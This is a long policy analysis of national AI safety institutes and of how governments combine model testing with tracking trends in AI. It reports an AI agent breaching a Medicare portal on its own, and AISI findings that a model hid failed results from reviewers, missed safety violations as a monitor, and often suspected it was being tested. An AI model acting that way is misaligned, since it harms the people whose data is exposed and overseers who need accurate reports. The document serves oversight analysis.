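
The last objection, which defenders of the American approach share, is that developers will tell an enforcer less than they would tell a partner. A company that could be fined for a misleading answer will probably have its lawyers check every sentence, and its engineers may be slow to mention problems nobody has asked about. The Commission seems aware of this. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal technical discussions with developers the Commission's "first tool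 of choice" and says the Office may use its formal powers where those discussions fall short.

The evidence from before August 2026 on how well voluntary cooperation works is mixed. Anthropic wanted governments to take its Mythos model seriously, and it offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access when nobody could compel it to, so the prospect of enforcement had not stopped it from cooperating. But many developers preferred to keep information about their training data to themselves, and published only sketchy summaries or none at all, although the law already required these summaries.

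## The case for coordinating or specialising: institutes in other countries

Britain's AISI has a large budget, a place at the centre of government, and agreements with developers that give it access to models before release. Few governments have any of these. A small country that copied it might end up with a team that could neither build its own tests nor see models before release. A more modest proposal is that such a country coordinate the experts it already has, or specialise in one part of the work, and rely on allies for the rest.

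The institutes' budgets differ widely. Kimberlee Weatherall (2026) compared them in Australian dollars in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*. Britain's 2025 spending review gave AISI around A$460 million. Canada's institute has about A$50 million over five years, Singapore's has about A$11 million a year, and Australia's has A$29.4 million over four years, or a little over A$7 million a year.

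More money would not solve the problem of access to models. The strongest closed models are American, and a foreign government can test one before release only if the developer agrees. In return, Britain can offer developers a large expert team and knowledge from its intelligence agencies, but most other countries have less to offer.

### Japan's secretariat

Japan set up its institute in February 2024 to support other organisations' work on AI safety. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) describes itself as a government-related organisation involving 12 ministries and agencies and five public bodies. Its secretariat is in the IPA, an information technology agency under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency, and a council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy on AI safety. The executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer of the insurer Sompo Holdings,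 which suggests Japan wanted a link with businesses that use AI.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's mandate is to study evaluation methods, act as a hub for Japanese companies and researchers, and help build international agreement. It mainly produces guides, including ones on red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), data quality and responding to AI incidents. It also ran a task force whose member organisations tried out evaluation tools and suggested improvements (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). This work helps companies adopt AI safely, but it is less useful to a minister who needs to know whether a new American model can hack into a power station.

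The partner bodies do much of the technical work. One of them, the research institute NICT, is developing a system that automatically probes generative AI with awkward questions. In October 2026 it announced plans with two companies, Preferred Networks and Sakura Internet, to put the system into use in the next financial year, according to 日本時事新聞's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026). The secretariat benefits from this research without hiring the researchers, but it presumably can't redirect them at short notice.

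Japan's AI Safety Institute, the clearest example of a coordinating institute, is moving towards testing, which suggests that Japan does not consider coordination enough. The institute lists in-house evaluation among its future directions in a status report, and the OECD already counts model evaluation studies among the institute's activities. In December 2025 the government planned to double the institute's staff, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025).

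### South Korea and Singapore: institutes inside research bodies

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 as an affiliate of ETRI, a state-funded research institute for electronics and telecommunications. The first director, Kim Myung-joo, stressed that it was not a regulator and would not hinder Korean companies expanding abroad. The institute began with eight people on loan from ETRI and planned to grow to about 30. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reported this as a shortage.

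The Korea AI Safety Institute has one section for policy and international work, one for evaluation and one for research. The policy and research sections are both tasked with "AI safety trend analysis", though following safety research and policy differs from forecasting what AI will be able to do. The institute's *AI Safety Policy* also lists responding to national security risks and advising on AI safety.

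Unlike AISI and the American CAISI, the Korean institute has a basis in law. South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024. According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the Act provides for an institute to research and analyse AI safety risks. It took effect on 22 January 2026 and also places duties on companies, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The science ministry, rather than the institute, administers the Act, so the institute can still present itself to companies as a partner.

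ETRI says it led more than five years of work on ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an international standard for testing AI systems. The work began long before the institute existed, so the credit belongs to ETRI as its host. But it shows why a government might put a new institute inside an old research body, whose staff already know how to get a standard through an international committee. *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025) reports that Kim also planned to use a sharp rise in funding in 2026 to expand testing.

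Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, its AI safety institute. The centre works with IMDA, the government agency for the digital economy, and has a $50 million grant that began in October 2022, before any AI safety institute existed. If the grant covers five years, its annual value is close to the A$11 million a year that Weatherall gives for the institute. Weatherall's figure would then probably overstate what Singapore spends on AI safety, because the centre also works on other digital trust technologies.

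The institute works on testing, safe model design, checking the origin and reliability of content, and governance. In one of its early projects, in November 2024, IMDA and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran an exercise to look for cultural bias in language models across several Asian countries. Singapore has since helped to lead international tests of models in many languages. This speciality makes sense for a small multilingual country. American developers have less reason to test in Malay or Tamil, and the language of a test can change its result a good deal, as NIST found with Kimi K2 Thinking.

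A university can publish freely and recruit from abroad, but it seems less suited to combining test results with secret intelligence, as AISI does.

### Canada, France and India: spreading the work

The Canadian AI Safety Institute shares the abbreviation CAISI with the American body but is closer to a research funder. The Government of Canada gave it C$50 million over five years (*Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024). An office in the industry ministry leads on policy and international relations, and most of the research happens elsewhere.

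Two bodies run the research programme of Canada's AI safety institute, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) funds projects that academics propose. It announced ten grants in June 2025 and two longer projects that November, one of them on fake AI-generated material in the courts. The National Research Council carries out projects that the government chooses, and had started 13 by the time of the note, on subjects such as detecting deepfakes and the risks of AI agents. The safety institute also has an agreement with Cohere, a Canadian AI developer.

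This lets ministers ask for research they need while leaving room for ideas they would not have had. But an academic research grant usually takes months to produce anything. According to The Logic, the institute's mandate includes testing models, and for an urgent test it would have to rely mainly on the National Research Council.

France joined up existing agencies rather than building a new one. LNE (2025) dates the opening of the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, INESIA, to 31 January 2025 and names its four members:

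- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science
- PEReN, a government unit that gives regulators technical help with digital platforms
- LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing

LNE alone had already carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, including language software and robots, over 15 years. Few of these can have involved anything like today's frontier models, but a laboratory with that history knows how to design a fair test. The risk in a federation is that each agency puts its own priorities first, because INESIA's members all have other jobs to do. ANSSI's other work will be most pressing during a major cyber attack, which is also when the government would most want its advice on a dangerous model.

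India announced its institute in January 2025 as part of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme. A hub under the ministry of electronics and information technology coordinates universities and other research partners, called spokes. They work on problems such as detecting deepfakes, reducing bias and making a model forget particular data. India has many languages and a large pool of engineers, so spreading the research widely makes sense. The Japanese institute lists ten members of the International Network, including Kenya but not India.

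### Australia's late start

Australia announced its institute on 25 November 2025, two years after Britain, and gave it a more ambitious role than most other institutes have. In his July 2026 speech *AI Safety Forum*, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, said, "We are not building a think tank. We are building a national testing capability." The institute belongs to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It is not a regulator, but it is also meant to help regulators respond to new risks and to promote Australia's interests in international AI governance.

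The testing may have started later than planned. In November 2025, officials told ministers that in-house testing of frontier AI would be running by 30 April 2026, according to a briefing released under freedom of information law, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026). On 25 May, the department's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) still described the institute as "currently being established". Charlton said in July that the institute had begun testing frontier models in its first month of operations, but "with technical partners", so it is unclear how much its own staff could do.

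The Australian AI Safety Institute also tracks trends, monitoring frontier models so that the government can anticipate new risks and watching how AI affects families and businesses. Its first projects include a framework for the risks that arise when many AI agents interact, which it is developing with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. For example, one company's purchasing agent and another's sales agent might each work as intended but cause harm when they interact. Few national institutes have made this a priority, so Australia could contribute expertise that its allies lack.

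### China's association

The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 around the time of the Paris AI summit, is harder to classify. Its founders presented it abroad as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, but it is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry.

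The association speaks for a group of well-connected researchers and policy advisers. Beijing presumably approved of its launch at such a prominent event, but a foreign government should not take the association's statements as commitments by the Chinese state. It serves as a point of contact for scientists abroad, as the Japanese institute does. It is also made up of existing bodies, like INESIA, although INESIA's members are all part of the French state.

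Some of the association's members test models themselves. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI, along with tests of a range of models. The laboratory also develops its own models, so it has the conflict of interest that led Britain to set up a public body.

The Cyberspace Administration of China has the legal power to require a security assessment before a company offers a chatbot to the public. The Chinese state therefore has more control over models than the British state does, which a comparison of the association with AISI alone would not show.

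### The designs side by side

"Early access" in the table means seeing a closed model before its developer releases it. "Unconfirmed" means the body has not publicly shown that it has such access.

| Body | Tests models itself | Has early access | Tracks trends | Writes standards or guides | Enforces law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: AISI | Yes | Yes, by agreement | Yes | Contributes to them | No |
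| United States: CAISI | Yes | Yes, by agreement | Mainly rivalry with China | Yes, voluntary ones | No |
| European Union: AI Office | Has the power to | Can demand access | In part, through its scientific panel | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Building the capacity | Unconfirmed | Collects information | Yes, mainly guides | No |
| South Korea | Yes, and expanding | Unconfirmed | Yes, mainly in AI safety | Mostly through its host | No |
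| Singapore | Yes, especially across languages | Unconfirmed | Not a main task | Yes, with IMDA | No |
| Canada | Through the research council | Unconfirmed | Not a main task | Some guidance | No |
| France | Through its members | Unconfirmed | Not a main task | Through its members | No |
| India | Through its partners | Unconfirmed | Not a main task | Through its partners | No |
| Australia | With technical partners | Unconfirmed, despite agreements with developers | Yes | Left to another office | No |
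| China's association | Members do | Unconfirmed | Not a main task | Through its members | No |

The largest gap is in early access. Korea could catch up with Britain on testing by hiring engineers and buying computing time, but it can't buy access to unreleased models. Australia's entry in the last column is the most likely to change. Its government plans a separate AI safety regulator to enforce standards on every frontier developer operating there, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

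### Judging a foreign model in a crisis

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 challenged the coordinating design. AISI published its own test results that month. In May, Japan was still negotiating for access and had ordered a review of its cybersecurity strategy, according to the OECD's *Japan Responds to AI Cybersecurity Threats from Anthropic's Mythos Model* (2026). The Japanese institute had signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October 2025, but evidently it did not guarantee access to a model this sensitive.

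The Japanese government and several banks got access to Mythos on 2 June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations to its programme, as Jiji Press reported in *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026). Organisations could use the model for cyber defence, by looking for weaknesses in their own systems. For a bank, that is probably more useful than another general test of how well the model can hack.

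Getting in does not seem to have depended on having an institute. The new countries included Germany, Italy, Spain and India, according to a Financial Times report cited by Business Today (2026). India is outside the International Network, and the other three belong to it only through the European Union.

Japan came through this episode reasonably well. It could read the British results in April, and few attackers could have used the model in the meantime because Anthropic was restricting access. Governments would have much less time with a model on general sale. OpenAI had been selling GPT-6.2 Astra for more than a week when AISI published its Zero Energy results, so a government that relied on published British tests would have learned how dangerous the model was only after its citizens could buy it.

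In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare data portal run by Services Australia, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* criticised how long OpenAI took to tell the agency and how it did so. It also faulted the government, whose procedures were good for malicious attacks but were not designed for an AI system that misbehaved on its own. Because nobody was sure whether this was a new kind of incident, its wider implications got little early attention across government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worry in Canberra.

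Australia could have learned of the breach sooner only from OpenAI, not from better model testing. The review recommends considering a legal duty to report such incidents by a deadline. Once the government knew, it needed someone to explain how unusual the incident was and bring the right agencies together, which a competent coordinator could do without testing models. Charlton had said that the institute would be the central source of expertise on such risks, but the review's executive summary does not mention the institute.

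### How much capacity a country needs of its own

The argument for a national minimum is that a government can't safely rely on others for all of its judgements. Charlton wants more "sovereign capability" to understand how AI systems behave in new situations. CEPA, a think tank, says governments do not want to depend on companies' own claims or on classified American assessments. Even the best foreign test may miss what matters locally, such as how a model behaves in Korean or whether it can break into the software that Australian hospitals use.

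Some experts have estimated what this minimum would cost. In a January 2026 survey of 139 AI safety professionals by the think tank Good Ancestors, cited by the website Failure First, 77% recommended an operating budget of at least A$25 million for the Australian institute. This is probably an annual figure, which would be more than three times what the institute gets. People who work on AI safety have an interest in such spending, so the survey is better evidence of what they want than of what Australia needs.

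The reply is that allies already have this capacity and will share it. Australia signed agreements with Britain and Canada in May 2026, and Charlton expects the British institute's experience to "flow directly" into Australia's. Having ten countries each spend five months building a range like Zero Energy would be wasteful. Running the test would be cheap by comparison, at about $2,000 for a dozen typical runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. If Britain shared a range, a small institute could run the test itself once the model was on sale, though the developer would still have to agree to switch off the safeguards.

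However, allies can only share what they have. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reports that American limits on foreign access to Mythos unsettled other countries' institutes, and that delegates at a meeting in Seoul asked Washington for earlier notice of any similar move. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that even Britain missed the model's pre-release tests in September, although a minister said in October that Britain would keep early access to new models. Countries that rely on Britain face the same uncertainty about access.

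A national testing team would still depend on access that a developer or the American government could refuse. The better reason to have one is to interpret what an ally sends. AISI's Zero Energy report, for example, is easy to misread without knowing why a setup error or a missing security team matters. People who have run such tests are more likely to recognise this, and they can practise cheaply on open-weight models without anyone's permission.

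An institute probably needs at least a small group of engineers who can rerun an ally's test, adapt it to local languages and systems, and explain the result to a minister the same day. Coordination alone does not provide this, as Japan seems to have concluded. Australia's A$7 million a year could pay for such a group, but not for much original research as well.

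## What does trend assessment add to a model test?

A government whose engineers can rerun an ally's test must still decide whether to pay other people to track the overall direction of AI. This work might seem unnecessary if evaluators test every important model, because ministers can then see from the results that scores are rising.

AISI published an example of each kind of work within two days in 2026. On 30 November it released a letter in which its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned the prime minister that AI might outpace human oversight. The Zero Energy results followed on 1 December. The NCSC turned the test results into advice for IT teams, who could have done very little with the letter. Andy Burnham used the letter to call for an international agreement. Zero Energy alone would have given him a reason to worry about two OpenAI models, but little idea of what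 to expect in 2027.

### The two jobs compared

| | Model test | Trend assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What can this model do, or tend to do, under these conditions? | Where is AI heading, how fast, and what should the government prepare for? |
| Thing studied | One model, sometimes with an older one for comparison | The whole field, including how companies use AI internally and models nobody has built yet |
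| Evidence | Scores and transcripts | Many test results, company figures, incident reports, expert opinion |
| Method | A controlled experiment, run several times | Comparison over time, extrapolation and judgement |
| Speed | Days or weeks | Quick for a single judgement, but the data behind a trend can take years to collect |
| Product | A technical report, and private feedback to the developer | A briefing, an indicator or a warning |
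| Main reader | The developer and security specialists | Ministers and senior officials |
| Typical error | Missing an ability that the model has | A false alarm, or a warning that comes too late |

A model test is deliberately narrow. AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) tests whether a model with its safeguards off can find a way through one simulated network. AISI also ran the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) calls the control model. Without that comparison, readers could not have told whether the newer models were unusually good or the network was unusually easy. A well-designed test therefore already includes a little trend assessment.

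Tests can be fast enough to change a product. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and gave OpenAI its first findings four days later, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With one layer of protection switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, presumably suppliers' checks on DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused them all. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. A general warning about AI and biology could not have led to this fix, because engineers need to know which version failed and on which requests.

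Some of these errors are also easier to discover than others. If evaluators miss an ability, a later test or a real attacker will probably reveal it. A false alarm is harder to recognise, because when a government acts on a warning and the harm never comes, the warning may have been wrong or the government may have prevented the harm. A late warning is easy to recognise, but only after it has stopped being useful. Ministers should therefore judge a trend unit partly on its reasoning at the time, which requires the unit to write that reasoning down.

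### Two years of tests in one report

AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, shows how much a government can learn by pooling its test results. The report draws mainly on AISI's own evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023, and AISI usually gave each model ten attempts at each task. The figures below come from that report, except for the jailbreak times, which come from the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. All these figures are now a year old and describe much weaker models than those of late 2026.

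| What AISI measured | Earlier result | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level hacking tasks | Just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% |
| Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Length of hacking task that a model completes half the time | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour |
| Success on simplified tests of self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers | 5% (2023) | 60% |
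| Time for AISI's experts to find a general way round a model's safeguards | Minutes | Several hours |

AISI reported that models beat experts by up to 60% on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology. The 60% is relative to the experts' score. Biologists with doctorates scored 38% on the biology questions, so a model that did 60% better scored about 61%. That is much better than the specialists, but the model still missed more than a third of the marks.

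The jailbreak figure is the weakest trend in the table because it compares only two models, released six months apart. AISI measured a 40-fold difference in the effort its experts needed to jailbreak the models for certain kinds of malicious request. It also found that safeguards varied a good deal between models, so part of the difference may come from the choice of models rather than from progress across the industry.

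Trend assessment compares models over time, so it can produce findings that no single test could. One example is the report's best-known finding, that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling about every eight months. Another is the estimate, based on outside data, that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. Both findings depend entirely on tests, so errors in the tests carry over into them.

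These mistakes affect a trend in different ways. If evaluators always measure half of a model's true ability, every point on the graph is too low, but the doubling time is still correct. If the tests get worse at drawing out ability as models improve, the measured doubling time is too long. Suppose evaluators measure all of a model's ability at the start, but only half of a newer model's ability 16 months later. If the measured task length grew from 10 minutes to 40, they would report a doubling time of 8 months. The true length would have grown from 10 minutes to 80, which is a doubling every 5.3 months.

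AISI acknowledged that it might generally underestimate models' maximum capabilities, and called its eight-month figure an upper bound. The pace could therefore have been faster, as AISI's later estimate of 4.7 months suggested.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) states that the report is neither a prediction nor an assessment of the current real-world risks from AI. That is fair, because controlled tests leave out factors such as attackers' motives and defenders' responses. But the factsheet also promises that the government will use the findings to inform policy and keep Britain ahead of fast-changing risks, which requires some view of what will happen next. An official who reads that a number doubles every eight months will assume it will keep doubling, even if the report makes no forecast. It would be safer for people who know the tests to make the forecast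 and explain its limits.

One of the report's findings also dated quickly. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* lists the finding that models still struggled with realistic hacking challenges that required success at several stages. Four months later, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack. The finding was correct when AISI published it, but a minister who wanted to know how long it would remain correct needed a forecast.

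### What the November 2026 letter rests on

The four-page letter of 29 November does make a judgement about the future. De Zoete and Burnikell argued that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They wrote that as AI systems took over more of the work, people might have less time to assess the dangers and weaker means of monitoring the systems. Nobody knew how to make sure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. The directors believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI could therefore advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

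Part of the evidence came from AISI's own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model hid failed results from reviewers. When it reviewed transcripts containing known safety violations, it missed the violations in 19% of cases, and in 51% when it could also read the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. In 85% of runs, the model suspected that someone was testing it.

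The 19% miss rate matters because developers increasingly need AI to check the work of other AI, since people can't read everything that thousands of agents write. The rise to 51% is surprising, because one would expect more information to help. One explanation is that plausible reasoning leads the reviewer to excuse the violation. If so, simply giving AI reviewers more to read would be a poor safeguard.

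But these results describe one model, while the directors claim that oversight could weaken over time. To support that claim, AISI would need to give the same transcripts to older models and to human reviewers. If people miss 30% of the violations, a model that misses 19% is an improvement on them. AISI's earlier study of cheating is also a reason for caution, because it found no consistent link between cheating and capability. The concern did have research behind it, however, as AISI published a separate study in May 2026 of how oversight might deteriorate as AI becomes more capable.

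Because the model suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs, it may conceal more in ordinary use than it did in the tests. If such suspicion becomes more common, governments will gradually learn less from behavioural tests and will have to give more weight to other evidence, such as incidents outside the laboratory and what developers see in their own daily use of the models.

### The companies' figures

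Testing a model can't tell AISI how much research it does at the company that built it. For that information, de Zoete and Burnikell relied on figures from the developers. Faisal reports that they cited OpenAI's figure, which valued the use of its research agents in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. They also cited Anthropic's estimate that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

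OpenAI's figure measures how much AI the company used, not how much the AI achieved. A company can double its use of agents and get far fewer than twice as many good ideas. The comparison with pay also looks more dramatic because shares make up a large part of many AI researchers' income.

Anthropic's figure is more relevant, but it depends on what counts as "leading" a piece of work. Anthropic based the estimate in its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work. The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is striking even if the ratings are rough. The share may not reach 100% as quickly, because companies will probably hand over the easiest work first.

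An outside assessment supports the claim that AI development is speeding up. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic in November and found that its models' benchmark scores had been growing at about twice their historical rate since October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. The assessment measures results as well as effort, but it covers only one company, and benchmark scores are only a rough guide to how useful or dangerous a model is.

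Even outside assessments depend on what a company lets others publish. At the parliamentary hearing on 30 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne published the transcript). Anthropic may have had good security reasons, but ministers would need this evidence most to judge whether oversight is keeping up.

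### What the judgement would lose without tests

The directors could not have reached their conclusion from any one of these sources. A test of GPT-6.2 Astra can show that today's best models make unreliable reviewers, but it cannot show how soon better models will arrive. The companies' figures suggest that better models may arrive quickly, but not whether they will be safe. The warning depends on both sources and on the assumption, which neither can prove, that safety methods will improve more slowly than the models.

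Without AISI's tests, the companies' figures and METR's findings would still support the letter's argument. But the government would have little evidence of its own about how the models behave, and it would have to rely on developers' claims for the half of the argument about oversight.

One such warning came in 2023, when the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* stated that "our ability to develop powerful systems outpaces our ability to make them safe". The institute had barely begun its work, so it had almost no test results to support this. The claim sounds much like the one in the letter, and a sceptic could reasonably ask what three years and a large budget have added.

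They have added evidence that outside researchers can check, which the 2023 sentence lacked. A researcher can dispute whether 19% is a high error rate, or whether benchmark scores are the right measure of progress. The letter also concerns AI systems doing a large share of AI research, which was mostly hypothetical in 2023.

### How the warning changed on its way to the public

De Zoete and Burnikell were highly uncertain about their overall conclusion. They also wrote that it was "highly uncertain" how far AI would take over its own development, and whether AI systems might one day create better ones without human involvement.

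Burnham read both passages aloud to the committee, including their stated uncertainty. Between them, he remarked that the prospect seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report, attributed that phrase to the letter, but in the transcript it is Burnham's own comment.

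Burnham's prepared statement went further. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he described the world as "approaching a dangerous tipping point" and wrote of systems that could build themselves "without human control", whereas the directors' phrase was "without any human involvement". A system can run without human involvement and still be under human control, as an autopilot is when the pilots can switch it off. Woollacott's headline, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026), kept "control" and added "soon". Readers who saw only the headline would have got a much more confident forecast than the one AISI made.

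Test results also lose their conditions when they are reported, such as when a headline leaves out that the safeguards were off. But readers can go back to the test report and see exactly what happened. A forecast's degree of confidence is a large part of its message, and it is easy to drop when it is expressed in a vague phrase.

The letter's central sentence says "could" but gives no probability or date. "Could" might mean a 5% chance or a 60% chance, and a prime minister might reasonably respond to those very differently. British intelligence analysts reduce this ambiguity by tying words such as "likely" to fixed ranges of probability. Even a wide range, such as 10% to 50% by the end of 2028, would have told Burnham more and been harder for a newspaper to report as a certainty, though some readers would find any number falsely precise on such an uncertain question.

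### What Burnham did with it

On the day AISI released the letter, Burnham announced a new cabinet committee on AI and an effort to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety through the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. He offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The institute has to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

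The dates rule out crediting all of this to the letter. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. He spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before de Zoete and Burnikell dated their letter. He told MPs that his intervention had come from conversations with the companies and other leaders as well as from AISI. Byrne pointed out that the principles resembled those in his committee's report from two weeks earlier.

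The letter more likely gave Burnham a public justification for a decision he had largely made. It was still useful, because MPs, journalists and other governments could see part of the reasoning, which they can't do with a private briefing. AISI may also have had more influence in earlier conversations than through the letter. Nobody outside government can tell, which is a general difficulty in judging a team whose main product is advice.

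A cyber attack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before. Burnham's office thought the attack's speed and nature suggested the use of AI, and Burnham ordered a review of cyber defences across government in response. The Budget had already provided another £500 million for cyber defence, testing frontier AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

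Burnham also told the committee that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Neither model tests nor company figures can supply this kind of trend evidence, because it concerns what attackers actually do. But the count may be unreliable, because victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI and may be more likely to suspect it when AI is in the news. The comparison also leaves out the totals, which could be seven reports after six or 700 after 600.

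### How strong is the reasoning?

The step from AI that helps with research to AI that improves itself is the most open to challenge. Ginns and colleagues define recursive self-improvement as a system proposing, carrying out, evaluating and adopting changes to itself or its successor without human involvement. Anthropic's 26% falls well short of that. *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Jackson for the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy non-profit, treats the difference between recursive self-improvement and routine AI development as a separate question. A government needs an answer before it can decide when to intervene, because every leading developer already uses AI in its work.

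Progress could also speed up for a while and then settle at a faster but steady pace. AI agents may write code quickly but still have to wait for computers to finish training a model, so doubling the number of agents would achieve little if computing power became the bottleneck. Even steady progress at twice the old rate would be difficult for a government whose laws take 19 months to pass. Oversight could fall behind without any AI system ever building its successor alone, so the directors' conclusion does not depend on full recursive self-improvement.

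AISI also has an interest of its own, because warning of a serious danger strengthens the case for its budget and its place near the prime minister. Its repeated statements of uncertainty count in its favour, since an organisation that only wanted attention would probably have left them out. Publishing the tests and data behind the warning would address this concern better, at least where that did not help attackers.

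The evidence supports the modest conclusion that AI's abilities could outpace oversight, but it does not establish that the world has nearly reached a tipping point. AISI could find out whether its concern is becoming more or less justified by repeating the transcript review on each major new model, with human reviewers for comparison, and comparing the results with the share of research that AI leads. If AI leads more of the research while AI reviewers miss fewer violations, oversight may be keeping up. If the error rate stays at 19% while AI's share of the research climbs from 26% towards 50%, the warning will look much stronger.

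## Where in government should trend tracking sit?

De Zoete and Burnikell wrote their November warning inside the institute whose tests they relied on, and in the same part of government as the prime minister who used the warning. This helped them get evidence and a hearing, but it also gives outsiders a reason to ask how free they were to write something different. A government could leave trend tracking with its testing institute, put it close to the head of government, give it to intelligence analysts, or pay someone outside government to do it.

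### The case for each home

Putting trend tracking in the testing institute gives forecasters access to its data. AISI's forecasters can see unpublished results and ask the person who ran a test whether a low score came from a weak model or a broken tool. They may also learn of new models sooner. According to *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026), AISI was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. Forecasters elsewhere in Whitehall would have had to wait for AISI to tell them about the models.

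A unit at the centre of government is better placed to get other ministries to act. Preparing hospitals for AI-assisted attacks is partly a job for the health ministry, which has no particular reason to listen to a team in a science department. The Pissarides Review, a three-year study of technology and work, made a similar argument in January 2025 when it recommended a Future of Work Unit at the centre (IFOW, *Building government capacity for the future of work*, 2026). Burnham has said that giving the AI minister a seat in cabinet "lifted the level of the conversation" about AI, though he was judging his own decision (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

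Intelligence analysts can read secret reports, which might reveal the existence of a model that a foreign laboratory keeps to itself and that AISI can't test. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO) combines such reports with diplomatic and public sources. Its staff have long practice in giving warnings, and they help to run crowd forecasting, in which many people estimate the chance of an event.

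Outside bodies such as METR and Epoch AI have the advantage of independence, because no minister can order them to soften a finding. But they see only what companies and governments choose to show them, and ministers can ignore them with few consequences. The International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts, is a partial exception, since over 30 governments nominated its advisory panel. It still depended on a government body, AISI, to convene the experts.

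Britain already avoids part of this problem in economic forecasting. Since 2010 the Office for Budget Responsibility, rather than the chancellor, has produced the official forecasts for the economy and public finances. Ministers can't change its conclusions, and the law gives it a right to the government information it needs. An AI equivalent would need a similar law, and would still depend on AI companies for much of its evidence.

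The first two British options have sat close together in government since July 2026, when Burnham moved AISI into the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also contains 10 Downing Street. The JIO belongs to the Cabinet Office too, so moving trend tracking there would change the staff's clearances and working rules more than their distance from the prime minister.

### Who does the work in Britain

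Seven British bodies help track AI or act on the findings. One of them, the AI Economics Institute, now includes the Future of Work Unit, which the government launched in January 2026.

| Body | Its job | Main overlap |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Tests models; tracks AI's direction and briefs decision makers | Jobs, foreign AI and cyber attacks |
| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Helps to defend British networks and follows what attackers do | Cyber trends and AI-agent incidents, with AISI |
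| Government Office for Science | Supports the chief scientific adviser; studies the longer term | Scenarios, with AISI and the AI Economics Institute |
| Joint Intelligence Organisation | Assesses threats from all sources and gives early warning | Foreign AI, with AISI |
| AI Economics Institute | Studies AI's effects on jobs, productivity and growth | Jobs and scenarios, with AISI |
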